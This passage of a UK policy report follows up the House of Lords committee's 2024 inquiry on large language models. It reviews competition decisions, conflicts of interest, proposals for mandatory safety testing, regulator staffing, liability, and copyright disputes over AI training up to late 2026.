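| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Not a merger under UK law |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Not a new merger; Microsoft had influence but had not gained control |

The CMA blocked none of the five deals, but it reached a view on competition only in the Inflection case, where Microsoft had hired most of a start-up's staff and licensed its technology. Its decision to count that as a merger was important because otherwise a large company could absorb a rival by recruiting its employees, without merger review. In the other four cases, the CMA considered only whether it had the power to investigate, so those decisions were not findings that the market was healthy.

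Merger law was designed for one company taking control of another. A cloud company can buy a minority stake in a model developer, supply its computing power and sell the model to its own customers. This may give the cloud company much of the advantage of ownership without meeting the legal test for a merger, so the CMA found the deals that worried the committee the hardest to review under merger law.

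The new digital markets law was meant to fill some of this gap, and its main powers took effect in January 2025. The CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then set rules for its conduct there. However, the company must already have substantial and entrenched market power, whereas the committee wanted the government to act before any company's position became entrenched.

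The first decisions, in October 2025, covered Google's search business and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. The search decision included the AI-generated answers at the top of Google's results, but not its Gemini assistant. In July, a CMA inquiry had recommended that the regulator consider the same status for Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. The CMA was therefore dealing with AI mostly through older markets that AI relies on. This may be sensible, since control of search and computing power is easier to prove than dominance in LLMs, where the leading model can change within months.

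The committee had wanted competition to carry more weight in AI policy, but in 2025 the government asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to give more weight to growth. In January, ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, on an interim basis. In May, they issued a new strategic steer, a non-binding statement of priorities, which asked the CMA to support growth and investment.

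The CMA made its decisions on Google and Apple, and its recommendation about Amazon, while Gurr was chair. This is evidence against seeing the appointment of a former Amazon executive as regulatory capture. The steer is a better reason for concern. A regulator that must consider investment has to weigh a certain benefit, such as a new data centre, against the benefits a competitor might have brought if it had got started, which are harder to estimate.

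### The charge of capture in 2026

Arguments about conflicts of interest continued after Hogarth left, and several involved Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the 2023 safety summit as prime minister, became a senior adviser to the company. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* described Anthropic as a stakeholder of the government and noted its February 2025 agreement with DSIT to explore uses of AI.

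Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that DSIT's public register had left out some of the AI interests of Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The department answered that he had declared all the relevant ones to it in full. If so, he had followed the rules, but the public still could not see the interests, which was the weakness the committee had found in 2023. Disclosure was better in another case. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of interest declaration and appointment process of Suzanne Ashman* publicly explained how the government's AI investment unit had recruited a senior official and kept her out of decisions involving her own interests.

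Clifford later accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister. She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by keeping someone out of particular decisions. The Lords committee had gone less far, accepting that some conflicts were inevitable and asking mainly for openness about them. Clifford's two roles were already public, so disclosing them again would not have solved anything.

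None of these cases shows that Anthropic received a favour, but they do connect the committee's worries about market concentration and regulatory capture. When only a few companies work at the forefront of a field, a government looking for experts will keep meeting people who have worked for those companies, invested in them or hope to join them. Concentration therefore leaves fewer independent advisers, which makes capture more likely.

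Opponents of regulation still used the accusation of capture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for the leading AI developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". He had said much the same about Anthropic in October 2025.

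Parts of the plan fit the accusation. Anthropic can afford evaluators and assessments more easily than a new company trying to catch up, and a slower race would benefit whoever was already ahead. The waiting period fits less well, because it would most set back the developer with the strongest model. A power to block training could also be used against Anthropic itself. Whether such a law protected established companies would depend heavily on how large or capable a model had to be for it to apply. Baroness Stowell raised this point with ministers in 2024, asking for an assurance that any new safety tests would cover only the largest and riskiest models.

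## Mandatory safety tests, regulators and liability

In paragraphs 210 to 220 of its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for mandatory safety tests for the most powerful models, which it called "high-risk high-impact". This was stricter than anything in the White Paper, yet much of the press initially presented the report as a complaint about too much caution. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* opened with a warning that the UK could miss out on an "AI goldrush".

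The AI Safety Institute would design the tests with industry, regulators and civil society. Developers would have to share the results with the government. If a model posed a credible threat to public safety, the government could suspend its release, order the developer to recall it, or order a website to take it down. It could also make a developer follow its safety recommendations.

### Why the committee distrusted promises

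In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give early access to their models "for research and safety purposes". More pledges followed at the Bletchley summit. The committee welcomed them but thought it "naïve" to believe that voluntary agreements would be enough in the long term (paragraph 218).

The committee was wary of relying on companies' promises, partly because the leaders who make them may leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. The committee concluded that the leaders with whom ministers make deals "can change overnight", and that their successors may think differently. It also doubted that governments and technology companies would stay on good terms forever, given 25 years of lawsuits and controversy.

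Governments also reverse their policies. The committee cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test information before release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An Act of Parliament is harder to undo, which is another reason to prefer legislation to a less formal arrangement.

The committee's other main reason was China. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, acknowledged that the UK had no testing agreements with Chinese firms, although China was likely to produce very capable models (paragraph 214). This is a good reason to doubt that promises are enough, but a weaker reason to make tests mandatory in Britain, because a British law would give ministers little power over a Chinese developer that has no staff or customers in the UK and publishes its model's weights online. *Guardrails for growth*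 (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that US and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Mandatory tests would therefore work best on companies that want British customers, and many of those companies already cooperate.

The committee also found that ministers had no clear way to stop a dangerous release. Camrose suggested the developer might be breaking an existing rule and could face some kind of penalty. But no safety benchmark had legal standing, and the bodies with similar powers, such as the Health and Safety Executive, were not designed for a technology used in every sector (paragraph 215). Camrose said any gap would be "a piece of evidence" for further regulation.

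### Which models to test, and what counts as a pass

In paragraph 216 the committee considered choosing models by their size, computing power, cost, general ability or ability in a particular dangerous field. The easiest measures to apply are the least informative. A cost threshold, for example, could miss a model made by cheaply customising a powerful open one.

The committee thought ability was probably the most important measure for deciding which models must be tested, and the hardest to use. Relying on ability is also circular, because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it. A law could avoid this by using computing power to decide which models need a short first test, and the result of that test to decide which need the full set of tests. The committee recommended a combination of measures that could change with the technology, but it gave no figures.

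Setting a pass mark for safety tests may be even harder. Adriano Koshiyama of Holistic AI told the committee that agreeing on one would be challenging. Developers had the skills to build safeguards, but their customers and the public would bear most of the consequences if those safeguards failed.

Tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in every 1,000 attempts. A test of 100 attempts would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a million attempts by the public would produce about 1,000 failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the instructions are for, and is as much a political question as a technical one.

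Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that AI did not yet have tests comparable to even the first stage of a medicine trial (paragraph 184). The committee was therefore asking for compulsory tests before good tests existed. The best defence of its proposal is that a duty to give testers access would have been useful immediately, even without a pass mark, and ministers could have added pass marks as the science improved.

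The committee also insisted that the tests must not create undue barriers, "particularly to open access providers". This is in tension with its own worry that open models cannot be recalled once released, which makes testing before release most important for them. The sensible compromise is to exempt weak open models and treat powerful ones at least as strictly as closed ones.

### How the tests fit with paragraph 187

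In paragraph 187, the committee said that "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs" (primary legislation means Acts of Parliament) was not currently appropriate. It thought the technology was too new and the risk of accidentally stifling innovation was too great.

The committee had heard the opposite case from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, who wanted governments to start regulating early and not give developers a "free pass". She said the rules for medicines and airlines showed that complicated technology could be regulated. The Glenlead Centre also warned that without its own law the UK would become a "rule-taker", because British businesses would follow stricter rules from elsewhere.

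Paragraph 187 leaves room for mandatory tests, although it looks like a rejection of them. In it, the committee argues against extensive legislation aimed only at LLMs, but a short Act about dangerous models would not be extensive and could apply to more than LLMs. The committee also calls for "enforceable" regulatory frameworks to be developed quickly.

The tests would still have needed an Act. Ministers cannot order a company to withdraw a lawful product unless Parliament has given them the power, and the committee had found that existing law did not clearly do so. The simplest solution would have been an Act that set out the powers and left the technical thresholds to secondary legislation, which ministers can update more quickly. Parliament would also have had to decide who held the powers. It could have turned AISI, then a team within DSIT, into a regulator, or given the powers to another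 body and kept AISI as its laboratory.

The committee explained none of this, which made its proposal easier to postpone. Donelan agreed in April 2024 that it was too early for primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs, but also that voluntary measures would not be enough forever. In its February 2024 response to the White Paper consultation, the government had said that "highly targeted" binding rules for developers of the most powerful systems "may be required". It went further in one passage of the April reply, saying that some binding measures "will ultimately be required".

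The government said it would act once its "understanding of risk has matured", but it did not say what evidence would show this, so nobody could hold it to the condition. It did promise to publish an update on new responsibilities for these developers by the end of 2024.

### Ten regulators and 23 officials

Mandatory tests would have covered only a few models. The White Paper relied on existing regulators for everything else, and the committee asked ten of them how many specialists they had. The table gives their answers in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

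| Regulator | AI governance specialists | Data and technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (communications) | 0, though more than 20 staff did related work | 60 data scientists and machine learning experts |
| Information Commissioner's Office | 9 | "A much larger number" on AI-related issues |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 data scientists |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 0 | 9 data scientists, 3 data engineers and 20 technologists |
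| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 1.5 | 2 data scientists |
| Ofqual (exams) | 0 | A range of data experts |
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | 1.5 | 82 data scientists |
| Financial Conduct Authority | No figure | More than 75 data scientists, and 3 staff in an AI laboratory |
| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 0 | 3 data scientists |
| Advertising Standards Authority | 0 | 5 data scientists |

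Excluding the Financial Conduct Authority, these regulators had the equivalent of 12 AI governance specialists between them, nine of them at the Information Commissioner's Office. Six regulators had none. The figures understate the capacity of some regulators, such as Ofcom, which clearly had plenty of people who understood the technology. They may overstate the Bank of England's capacity, because many of its data scientists worked on monetary policy.

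The Equality and Human Rights Commission was in the weakest position. It would have to deal with much of the discrimination the committee expected from LLMs, but it had no specialists of either kind and too little money to pursue legal remedies (paragraph 198).

Regulators also differed in their legal powers, so more staff would not have solved the whole problem. At the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's hearing on 17 October 2023, Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute said that only some could write rules. Some had little power to demand information, and some had to go to court to enforce anything, which made quick action difficult. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute added that very few could investigate the developer of a model, as opposed to the business using it. The Royal Academy of Engineering pointed out that no regulator was directly responsible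 for accuracy, bias or the ability to explain a model's answers.

The central functions, government teams promised in the White Paper, were supposed to deal with such gaps. DSIT told the committee that they had 23 staff, of whom ten evaluated risks and 13 covered AI analysis, coordination with regulators and delivery. Even if all 13 had worked only on coordination, there would have been about one person for every seven of the UK's roughly 90 regulators.

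The committee blamed the slow progress on "prioritisation choices" (paragraph 195), and the government's reply partly supports this. Almost 13 months after the White Paper, the government said that it had set up risk assessment first and that its next step was to "formally establish regulator coordination structures". Starting with risk assessment was reasonable, since officials need to know what the risks are before assigning them, but regulators were meanwhile supposed to be applying the White Paper's principles.

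The committee wanted the main regulators to have standard powers to gather information and audit AI systems, with penalties serious enough to deter the worst offenders (paragraph 201). The government promised to review gaps in regulators' powers and asked key regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. The government also gave regulators £10 million, a tenth of the AI Safety Institute's budget for its first two years, and admitted that this was not a "fix all". Shared equally among 90 regulators, it would come to about £110,000 each, enough to employ one or two specialists for a year.

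The committee wanted accredited private auditors to check AI systems against agreed standards, much as accountants check company finances, and it wanted the government to buy only from suppliers that met those standards (paragraphs 221 to 227). With auditors doing these checks, regulators would not have to examine every model themselves, and their small staffs could oversee more systems. But an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, so regulators would still need enough expertise to spot a bad audit.

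AISI has since grown to more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister's statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). These specialists help with the most advanced models but do much less for an equality regulator investigating recruitment software. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, still listed the limits of regulators' action among the problems with existing protections. In September 2026 the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator, which the White Paper had specifically rejected.

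### Who is liable when a model causes harm

A regulator can punish a company, but someone who has been harmed usually wants compensation, and it may be unclear who owes it. The Alan Turing Institute called this the "many hands" problem.

Suppose a software company customises a developer's model to summarise hospital letters and sells the software to a doctor's surgery. One summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, the doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient nearly dies. Perhaps the doctor should have read the original letter. Perhaps the software company used too few letters about allergies when it customised the model. Or the original model may have tended to leave out short but important details, and its developer may have known this without telling anyone.

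The patient would probably make a claim against the surgery, because she never dealt with the other two. The surgery could try to recover the money from the software company, and the software company from the developer. But each contract may limit what the seller has to pay, and the developer's terms may forbid medical use. To prove that the original model was at fault, the surgery or the software company would also need training and test records that only the developer has. If these claims failed, the surgery would bear the cost, although it knew less about the model than either company. The problem is worse with an open access model, because the software company may have downloaded it without speaking to the developer.

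Zoë Webster of BT told the committee that uncertainty about liability already worried businesses and was limiting adoption. BT might be held responsible for a model when "we have no idea what data it was trained on". Clearer liability could therefore help the industry as well as the people it harms. Rob Sherman of Meta thought there should be responsibility at "every level of the chain". That is hard to disagree with, but it does not settle how much each company should pay.

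The Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission thought they could act against companies anywhere in the chain, whereas Ofcom said it concentrated on the services people use.

John McDermid of the University of York compared LLMs with aircraft, where the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless a customer has made a mistake, such as poor maintenance. He thought the comparison was inexact, because other companies customise LLMs after development. But he thought the technology "far too complex to transfer liability to the user", and suggested consulting the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales.

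The committee adopted his suggestion in paragraph 209. It also asked the government to give an initial position in its response to the White Paper consultation, but ministers published that response only four days after the committee's report, so they had little chance to comply.

In April 2024 the government largely agreed with the committee's assessment of the problem. The government's early findings were that businesses using AI could be "on the hook" for risks they could not fully understand or reduce, and that developers could be hard to hold to account. It said it was engaging "legal experts" to review liability, but did not mention the Law Commission in that answer.

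The Law Commission has since published a discussion paper on AI and the law, in July 2025, which made no recommendations. Two months later it announced a review of product liability. The current rules, which date from 1987, let people claim for an injury from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but it is unclear how far they apply to software. Reform could help the patient in the example, but it would probably do less for a company like BT, because the 1987 rules do not cover a business's financial losses. Neither project is the review of the whole LLM supply chain that the Lords committee wanted, and in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed liability among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

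### Legislation since 2024

The Conservatives lost office before their promised update on developers' responsibilities was due. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for new laws, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but did not include an AI bill.

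By December 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill devoted to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records a speaker in the Lords complaining that "wait and see" had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action". In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for legislation covering the entire supply chain. The committee's 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for both developers and the businesses using their models, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that peers also wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

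AISI has no statutory power to demand access to a model, and doubts about the voluntary arrangement emerged within months of the Lords report. In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, according to Wired-Gov. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, adds that the MPs asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused.

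Voluntary access has lasted better than the word "naïve" might suggest. In October 2026 AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the American government "to retain access" to models before release. The UK was negotiating for access that a law could have required, at least from companies doing business there.

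*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. One argument against making AISI a regulator is that developers may speak more openly to scientists who cannot punish them. Giving the legal powers to a separate body would preserve more of that openness, though developers would still expect AISI's findings to reach that body.

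The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Ministers started with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament and protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. They tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow, so the amendment alone would not settle the detailed rules.

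In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the new clause as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise them if they refuse. A developer could fall within the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. The 2024 proposal would have selected models for the danger they posed, whereas the new clause might not cover a very dangerous model if no essential service used it.

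Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause and that Britain depends on quick access to foreign models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These delays matter, but the UK had no frontier AI law to cause them. The gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU gives a rough idea of how many more releases stricter rules might affect, although the EU's other digital laws could explain it.

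Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far a wider law should go and which risks it should address. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The gaps it listed include the lack of powers to access models and to halt their deployment. The Lords committee had asked for both powers almost three years earlier.

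The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. It also allows the European Commission to restrict or recall a model. The United States has no equivalent federal law, though California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

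## Copyright and the training of AI models

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee criticised ministers most strongly over copyright. In its executive summary, after warning about market power and regulatory capture, it said it had "even deeper concerns" about the government's commitment to fair play over copyright. Developers had trained LLMs on enormous numbers of books, articles and pictures, often without asking or paying the owners, whom the committee called rightsholders. The committee considered whether this was lawful and fair, and what the government should do, in chapter 8 (paragraphs 228 to 259).

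### What UK law allows

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows the owner of a work to authorise or forbid certain uses of it. The most important of these for AI is copying, which includes storing a work electronically. Anyone who copies all or a substantial part of a protected work needs the owner's permission, usually a licence, unless an exception in the Act applies.

Copyright protects the way something is expressed, and leaves facts, ideas and methods free for everyone to use. For example, the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a journalist may repeat the facts in another journalist's article but not its wording. Developers can make a similar argument, since they want a model to learn general patterns from text rather than keep the text. But a computer has to copy an article before it can learn from it. Before training starts,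 a crawler downloads the page, the developer stores it in a dataset, and software cleans it and breaks it into tokens, which are words or parts of words turned into numbers.

The exception for text and data mining (section 29A) lets someone with lawful access to a work copy it so that a computer can look for patterns, solely for non-commercial research. The Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) explains this rule for the public. A university team studying how newspapers write about climate change could rely on it, but a company training a model to sell could not.

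The exception for temporary copies (section 28A) has more conditions. The copy must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process and have no economic value of its own. Its sole purpose must be to transmit the work over a network or to enable a lawful use of it. The exception covers the copy a browser makes when someone reads a web page. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright scholar at Brunel University, told the committee that the exception was narrow and did not cover LLMs. Brunel University's *HoL Communications and Digital Committee* also highlights this view. Others disagreed (paragraph 239). Bosher's reading seems stronger for an ordinary training dataset, which is valuable in itself and may be kept for months. A developer that deleted each page within seconds would have a better case, but would still have to show that the use was lawful.

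In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government body responsible for copyright policy, proposed extending the mining exception to all commercial work. Rightsholders could still have charged for access to their work, but they could not have stopped people who paid for access from mining it. The committee criticised the plan in its earlier report on the creative industries, a sector the government valued at £108 billion. In April 2023 the government confirmed that it had dropped the "broad copyright exception". It instead set up a working group to write a voluntary code by that summer, but the group had not produced one when the committee reported in February 2024.

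### Does a trained model hold the works?

Copyright is territorial, so it matters whether the finished model is a copy. If the developer makes copies only while preparing and training the model, the law of the country where that happened applies, so a British novelist whose books were used to train a model in California has to rely on American law. If the model contains copies, people who bring it into the UK or distribute it there may be dealing in copies, wherever the training took place.

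Most of the technical evidence suggested that a model does not store the works it is trained on. In paragraph 238 the committee cited Andres Guadamuz, a legal academic, who said the final model contains only statistical representations of its training data. Jonas Andrulis, chief executive of the German developer Aleph Alpha, said it was technically impossible to trace a word or sentence back to even a handful of sources. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind accepted that rightsholders would have "very valid" concerns if a model directly reproduced their work, and said his company tried to prevent this.

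A set of numbers can also be a copy, as a compressed music file is. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere showed that they could extract almost all of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, an open access model from Meta. The model had memorised far less of most other books they tested. Whether a model contains a copy of a work may therefore depend on the work, and a famous book that appears many times in the training data is more likely to be recoverable than an obscure one.

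Bosher told the committee that comparing an LLM to a person reading a book was misleading because developers had a commercial purpose, and that what mattered was "why you are doing it". Her approach has the advantage that it would still apply if the technology changed. But it is an incomplete description of current UK law, because a court first has to decide whether anybody has copied anything, and considers the purpose mainly when a defendant relies on an exception.

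### The case for payment and the case against it

Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, argued that developers were infringing copyright on "an absolutely massive scale" when they collected, stored and handled the material. He said models' answers showed that developers had used Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The *Financial Times* told the committee that developers had chosen not to use legal ways to get its journalism. The Guardian Media Group called the arrangement a "one sided bargain" and warned that good journalism freely available online would decline. If readers get a newspaper's reporting from a chatbot, the newspaper loses the visits that fund it.

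Microsoft replied that mining "publicly available and legally accessed" works was not infringement, because copyright does not extend to ideas and everyone should be free to read and learn. This is a serious argument, but it would not defend the use of pirated books, because those were not legally accessed. OpenAI said it believed that "copyright law does not forbid training". Stability AI relied on fair use, an American doctrine with no direct equivalent in Britain. Meta, Stability AI and Microsoft also warned that less data would mean worse or more biased models, which would harm users as well as developers.

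OpenAI told the committee, in its most quoted sentence, that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". That was probably true, since copyright covers almost everything people have written in recent decades, including blog posts and private letters. But rightsholders wanted developers to get permission to use copyrighted works, not to do without them, and OpenAI said in the same submission that it already had partnership deals with publishers such as the Associated Press. The Society of Authors agreed that AI systems "would simply collapse" without creators' works, and concluded that developers should pay for them.

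The stronger form of OpenAI's argument is that a developer can negotiate with a hundred large publishers but not with millions of people who have each written something on a website. A law requiring permission from all of them might rule out the current way of building models, even if most of them would not have minded.

### Opt-in, opt-out and licensing

An opt-in system bars developers from using a work until its owner agrees, while an opt-out system lets them use it unless the owner has objected. Stability AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha all favoured an opt-out. The choice matters because most owners will probably do nothing, so the default will usually determine whether developers may use their work.

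Getty Images called the opt-out approach "ask for forgiveness later" and said it contradicted the basic principle that permission comes first. Publishers' Licensing Services said an opt-out would not help with works already used, because a model cannot easily unlearn them. But Richard Mollet of the information company RELX told members that the EU's system, which allows commercial mining unless owners reserve their rights, "operates tolerably well".

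An opt-out also needs a practical way to object. A website can publish a short file that asks particular crawlers to stay away, but DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, said publishers hesitated to use it because they could not always tell whether a crawler was collecting pages for search or for AI training (paragraph 251). Blocking the crawler might therefore remove them from search results, which bring them many of their readers. In September 2023, Google had introduced a setting that let publishers keep their pages out of its chatbot's training while staying in its search results, but the setting did not cover the AI answers that Google was starting to put into search.

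Collective licensing might solve part of the problem of scale. An organisation such as the Copyright Licensing Agency grants one licence on behalf of many owners and shares out the money. The agency told the committee that such schemes were already practical, but the IP Federation, which represents companies on intellectual property, said that licensing was "not feasible for large scale AI". The committee noted that some businesses reportedly offered access to trillions of words, the same order of magnitude as the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 models of April 2024.

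The money might still disappoint many creators. If a developer paid £100 million a year, divided equally among 100 million works, a newspaper group with a million articles would receive £1 million and a novelist with ten books would receive £10. A fairer scheme would pay more for a novel than for a short news item, but the total would still be divided among a very large number of owners.

### What the committee decided and what it left open

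The committee criticised technology companies' use of copyrighted work on moral grounds but mostly avoided judging whether it was legal. In paragraph 245 it said it was not fair for the companies to make vast sums from rightsholders' data "without permission or compensation". In the next paragraph it called the application of the law to LLMs "complex". It did not find that any developer had broken UK law, although its statement that the value of LLMs "does not warrant the violation of copyright law" could be misread as such a finding.

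The committee also wrote that the principles of copyright were clear: to reward creators, prevent use without permission and encourage innovation. They are less clear than this suggests, because copyright has never given authors control over every profitable use of their work. Microsoft's argument that ideas are free rests on an equally old principle. A songwriter may study the Beatles and earn a fortune from what she learns without owing them anything. The committee needed to explain why a company that does this with software, on millions of works at once, should be treated differently. Bosher's point about commercial purpose does not explain it, since the songwriter also wants to be paid. A better reason is that a model can compete with all the people it learned from at almost no cost, so under the old balance between authors and learners, authors may no longer earn enough to produce new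 work.

The committee was on firmer ground when it criticised the government for having no stated view. Viscount Camrose, the minister for both AI and intellectual property, told members that he worried about committing himself because so much depended on context, and that the government was waiting for the courts. Rob Sherman of Meta thought the courts would take "a decade or more". The committee added that judges might decide cases on narrow grounds, or the parties might settle, while the disputed practices became normal business. It made five requests:

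1. Publish a view on whether copyright law protects rightsholders well enough, and if the law is seriously uncertain, set out options for changing it (paragraph 247).
2. If the IPO's talks had not succeeded by spring 2024, set out options and prepare to settle the dispute definitively, with legislation if necessary (paragraph 249).
3. Make sure the code lets creators exercise their rights, whether by opting in or out, and have developers disclose what their crawlers are for (paragraph 252).
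4. Work with licensing bodies and owners of data to create large, high-quality datasets, and use public procurement to encourage good practice (paragraph 256).
5. Put into the code a way for rightsholders to check training data (paragraph 259).

The request about training data is probably the most important, because the others are hard to enforce without it. An author who does not know that a developer has used her book cannot sue or ask the developer to license it. Google DeepMind said such a scheme would be technically "challenging". PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, answered that the developers had designed the product and should have built record-keeping into it from the start.

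### The letters of 2024

Two of the five requests depended on a voluntary code. Four days after the committee's report, the government announced that the working group would not be able to agree on one. Conway had told members that the talks would fail unless ministers and technology companies first acknowledged how copyright law applied to AI. He had also asked for a "legislative handbrake" in case the talks failed.

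In its formal reply in April 2024, the government did not take a side on whether unlicensed training was lawful. In a letter of 2 May, Baroness Stowell called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". Computing's *House of Lords Committee slams government inaction on LLM copyright misuse* quotes her as calling the Intellectual Property Office's talks a "failed series of roundtables" and the government's reluctance to act "a de facto endorsement" of what technology companies were doing. She contrasted the talks with the roughly £400 million that ministers had found for the AI Safety Institute. She also raised the possibility that a few large publishers would get licensing deals while smaller ones lost out.

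Donelan (2024) answered on 16 May that it was "not the Government's role to comment on legal cases". She accepted that the copyright framework might need "legal clarification" and new technical solutions, and she wanted creators to have more control over their work. She had also agreed with her American counterpart to discuss making companies more open about their training data. But she proposed no legislation and set no date.

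Donelan's reason for staying silent was only partly convincing. Ministers should not tell a judge how to decide a particular case, but the committee had asked for a view of the law in general, and the Intellectual Property Office already publishes guidance on what the exceptions to copyright allow. She may have had a better reason that she did not give. An official opinion that training infringed copyright could have driven developers away, while the opposite opinion would have angered the creative industries. The prime minister called a general election six days after her letter.

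### The consultation and the fight in the Lords

The Labour government opened a consultation on 17 December 2024 with four options: leave the law unchanged, require a licence in every case, allow commercial data mining with no opt-out, or allow it unless the copyright owner had opted out, with rules on transparency. Ministers preferred the last option. This did not directly contradict the committee, which had been willing to accept either an opt-out or an opt-in as long as creators could use it in practice.

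Most people in the creative industries thought that they could not. More than 1,000 musicians protested by putting their names to an album of recordings of empty studios. The government received 11,520 responses, and Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reports that just 3% of respondents backed the government's preferred option. Many responses were based on template letters, so that figure reflects how well each side organised more than public opinion. Some people in AI and research also criticised the opt-out, because they thought it would be more restrictive than other countries' rules and so would not make the UK competitive.

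Peers led by Baroness Kidron, a film director and crossbencher, meanwhile tried to add copyright rules to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which mostly concerned other matters. In January 2025 the Lords voted by 145 to 126 for her amendments, which would have required crawler operators to disclose who they were, why they were collecting material and which works they had taken. This would have put two of the committee's requests into law. The Commons removed the amendments. Between 12 May and 4 June the Lords defeated the government four more times over narrower versions, once by 287 votes to 118, but the Commons, where Labour had a large majority, rejected those too.

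Peers had first demanded a duty on AI companies, but the unelected chamber gave way, as it normally does. Under the compromise described in Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), the government had to publish an economic assessment of its four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI. Ministers had nine months to do so from the passing of the Act on 19 June 2025, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*.

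### Getty Images v Stability AI

The courts had their first chance to provide the clarity that ministers were waiting for in a case between Getty Images and Stability AI, both of which had given evidence to the committee. Getty sued in London in January 2023, accusing Stability of training the image model Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's photographs. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and abandoned its claim that the training had infringed copyright. It also dropped its copyright claim about the pictures the model produced.

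Getty's claim of secondary infringement remained. Popple and Acton (2026) explain that Getty accused Stability of importing or distributing an "article" that it knew, or had reason to believe, was an "infringing copy". The rule exists to stop people bringing pirated goods into the country. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded model could in principle count (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she rejected the claim because, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway, the trained model did not store or reproduce Getty's works. She found only limited trade mark infringement, because early versions of the model had sometimes produced pictures with something like Getty's watermark.

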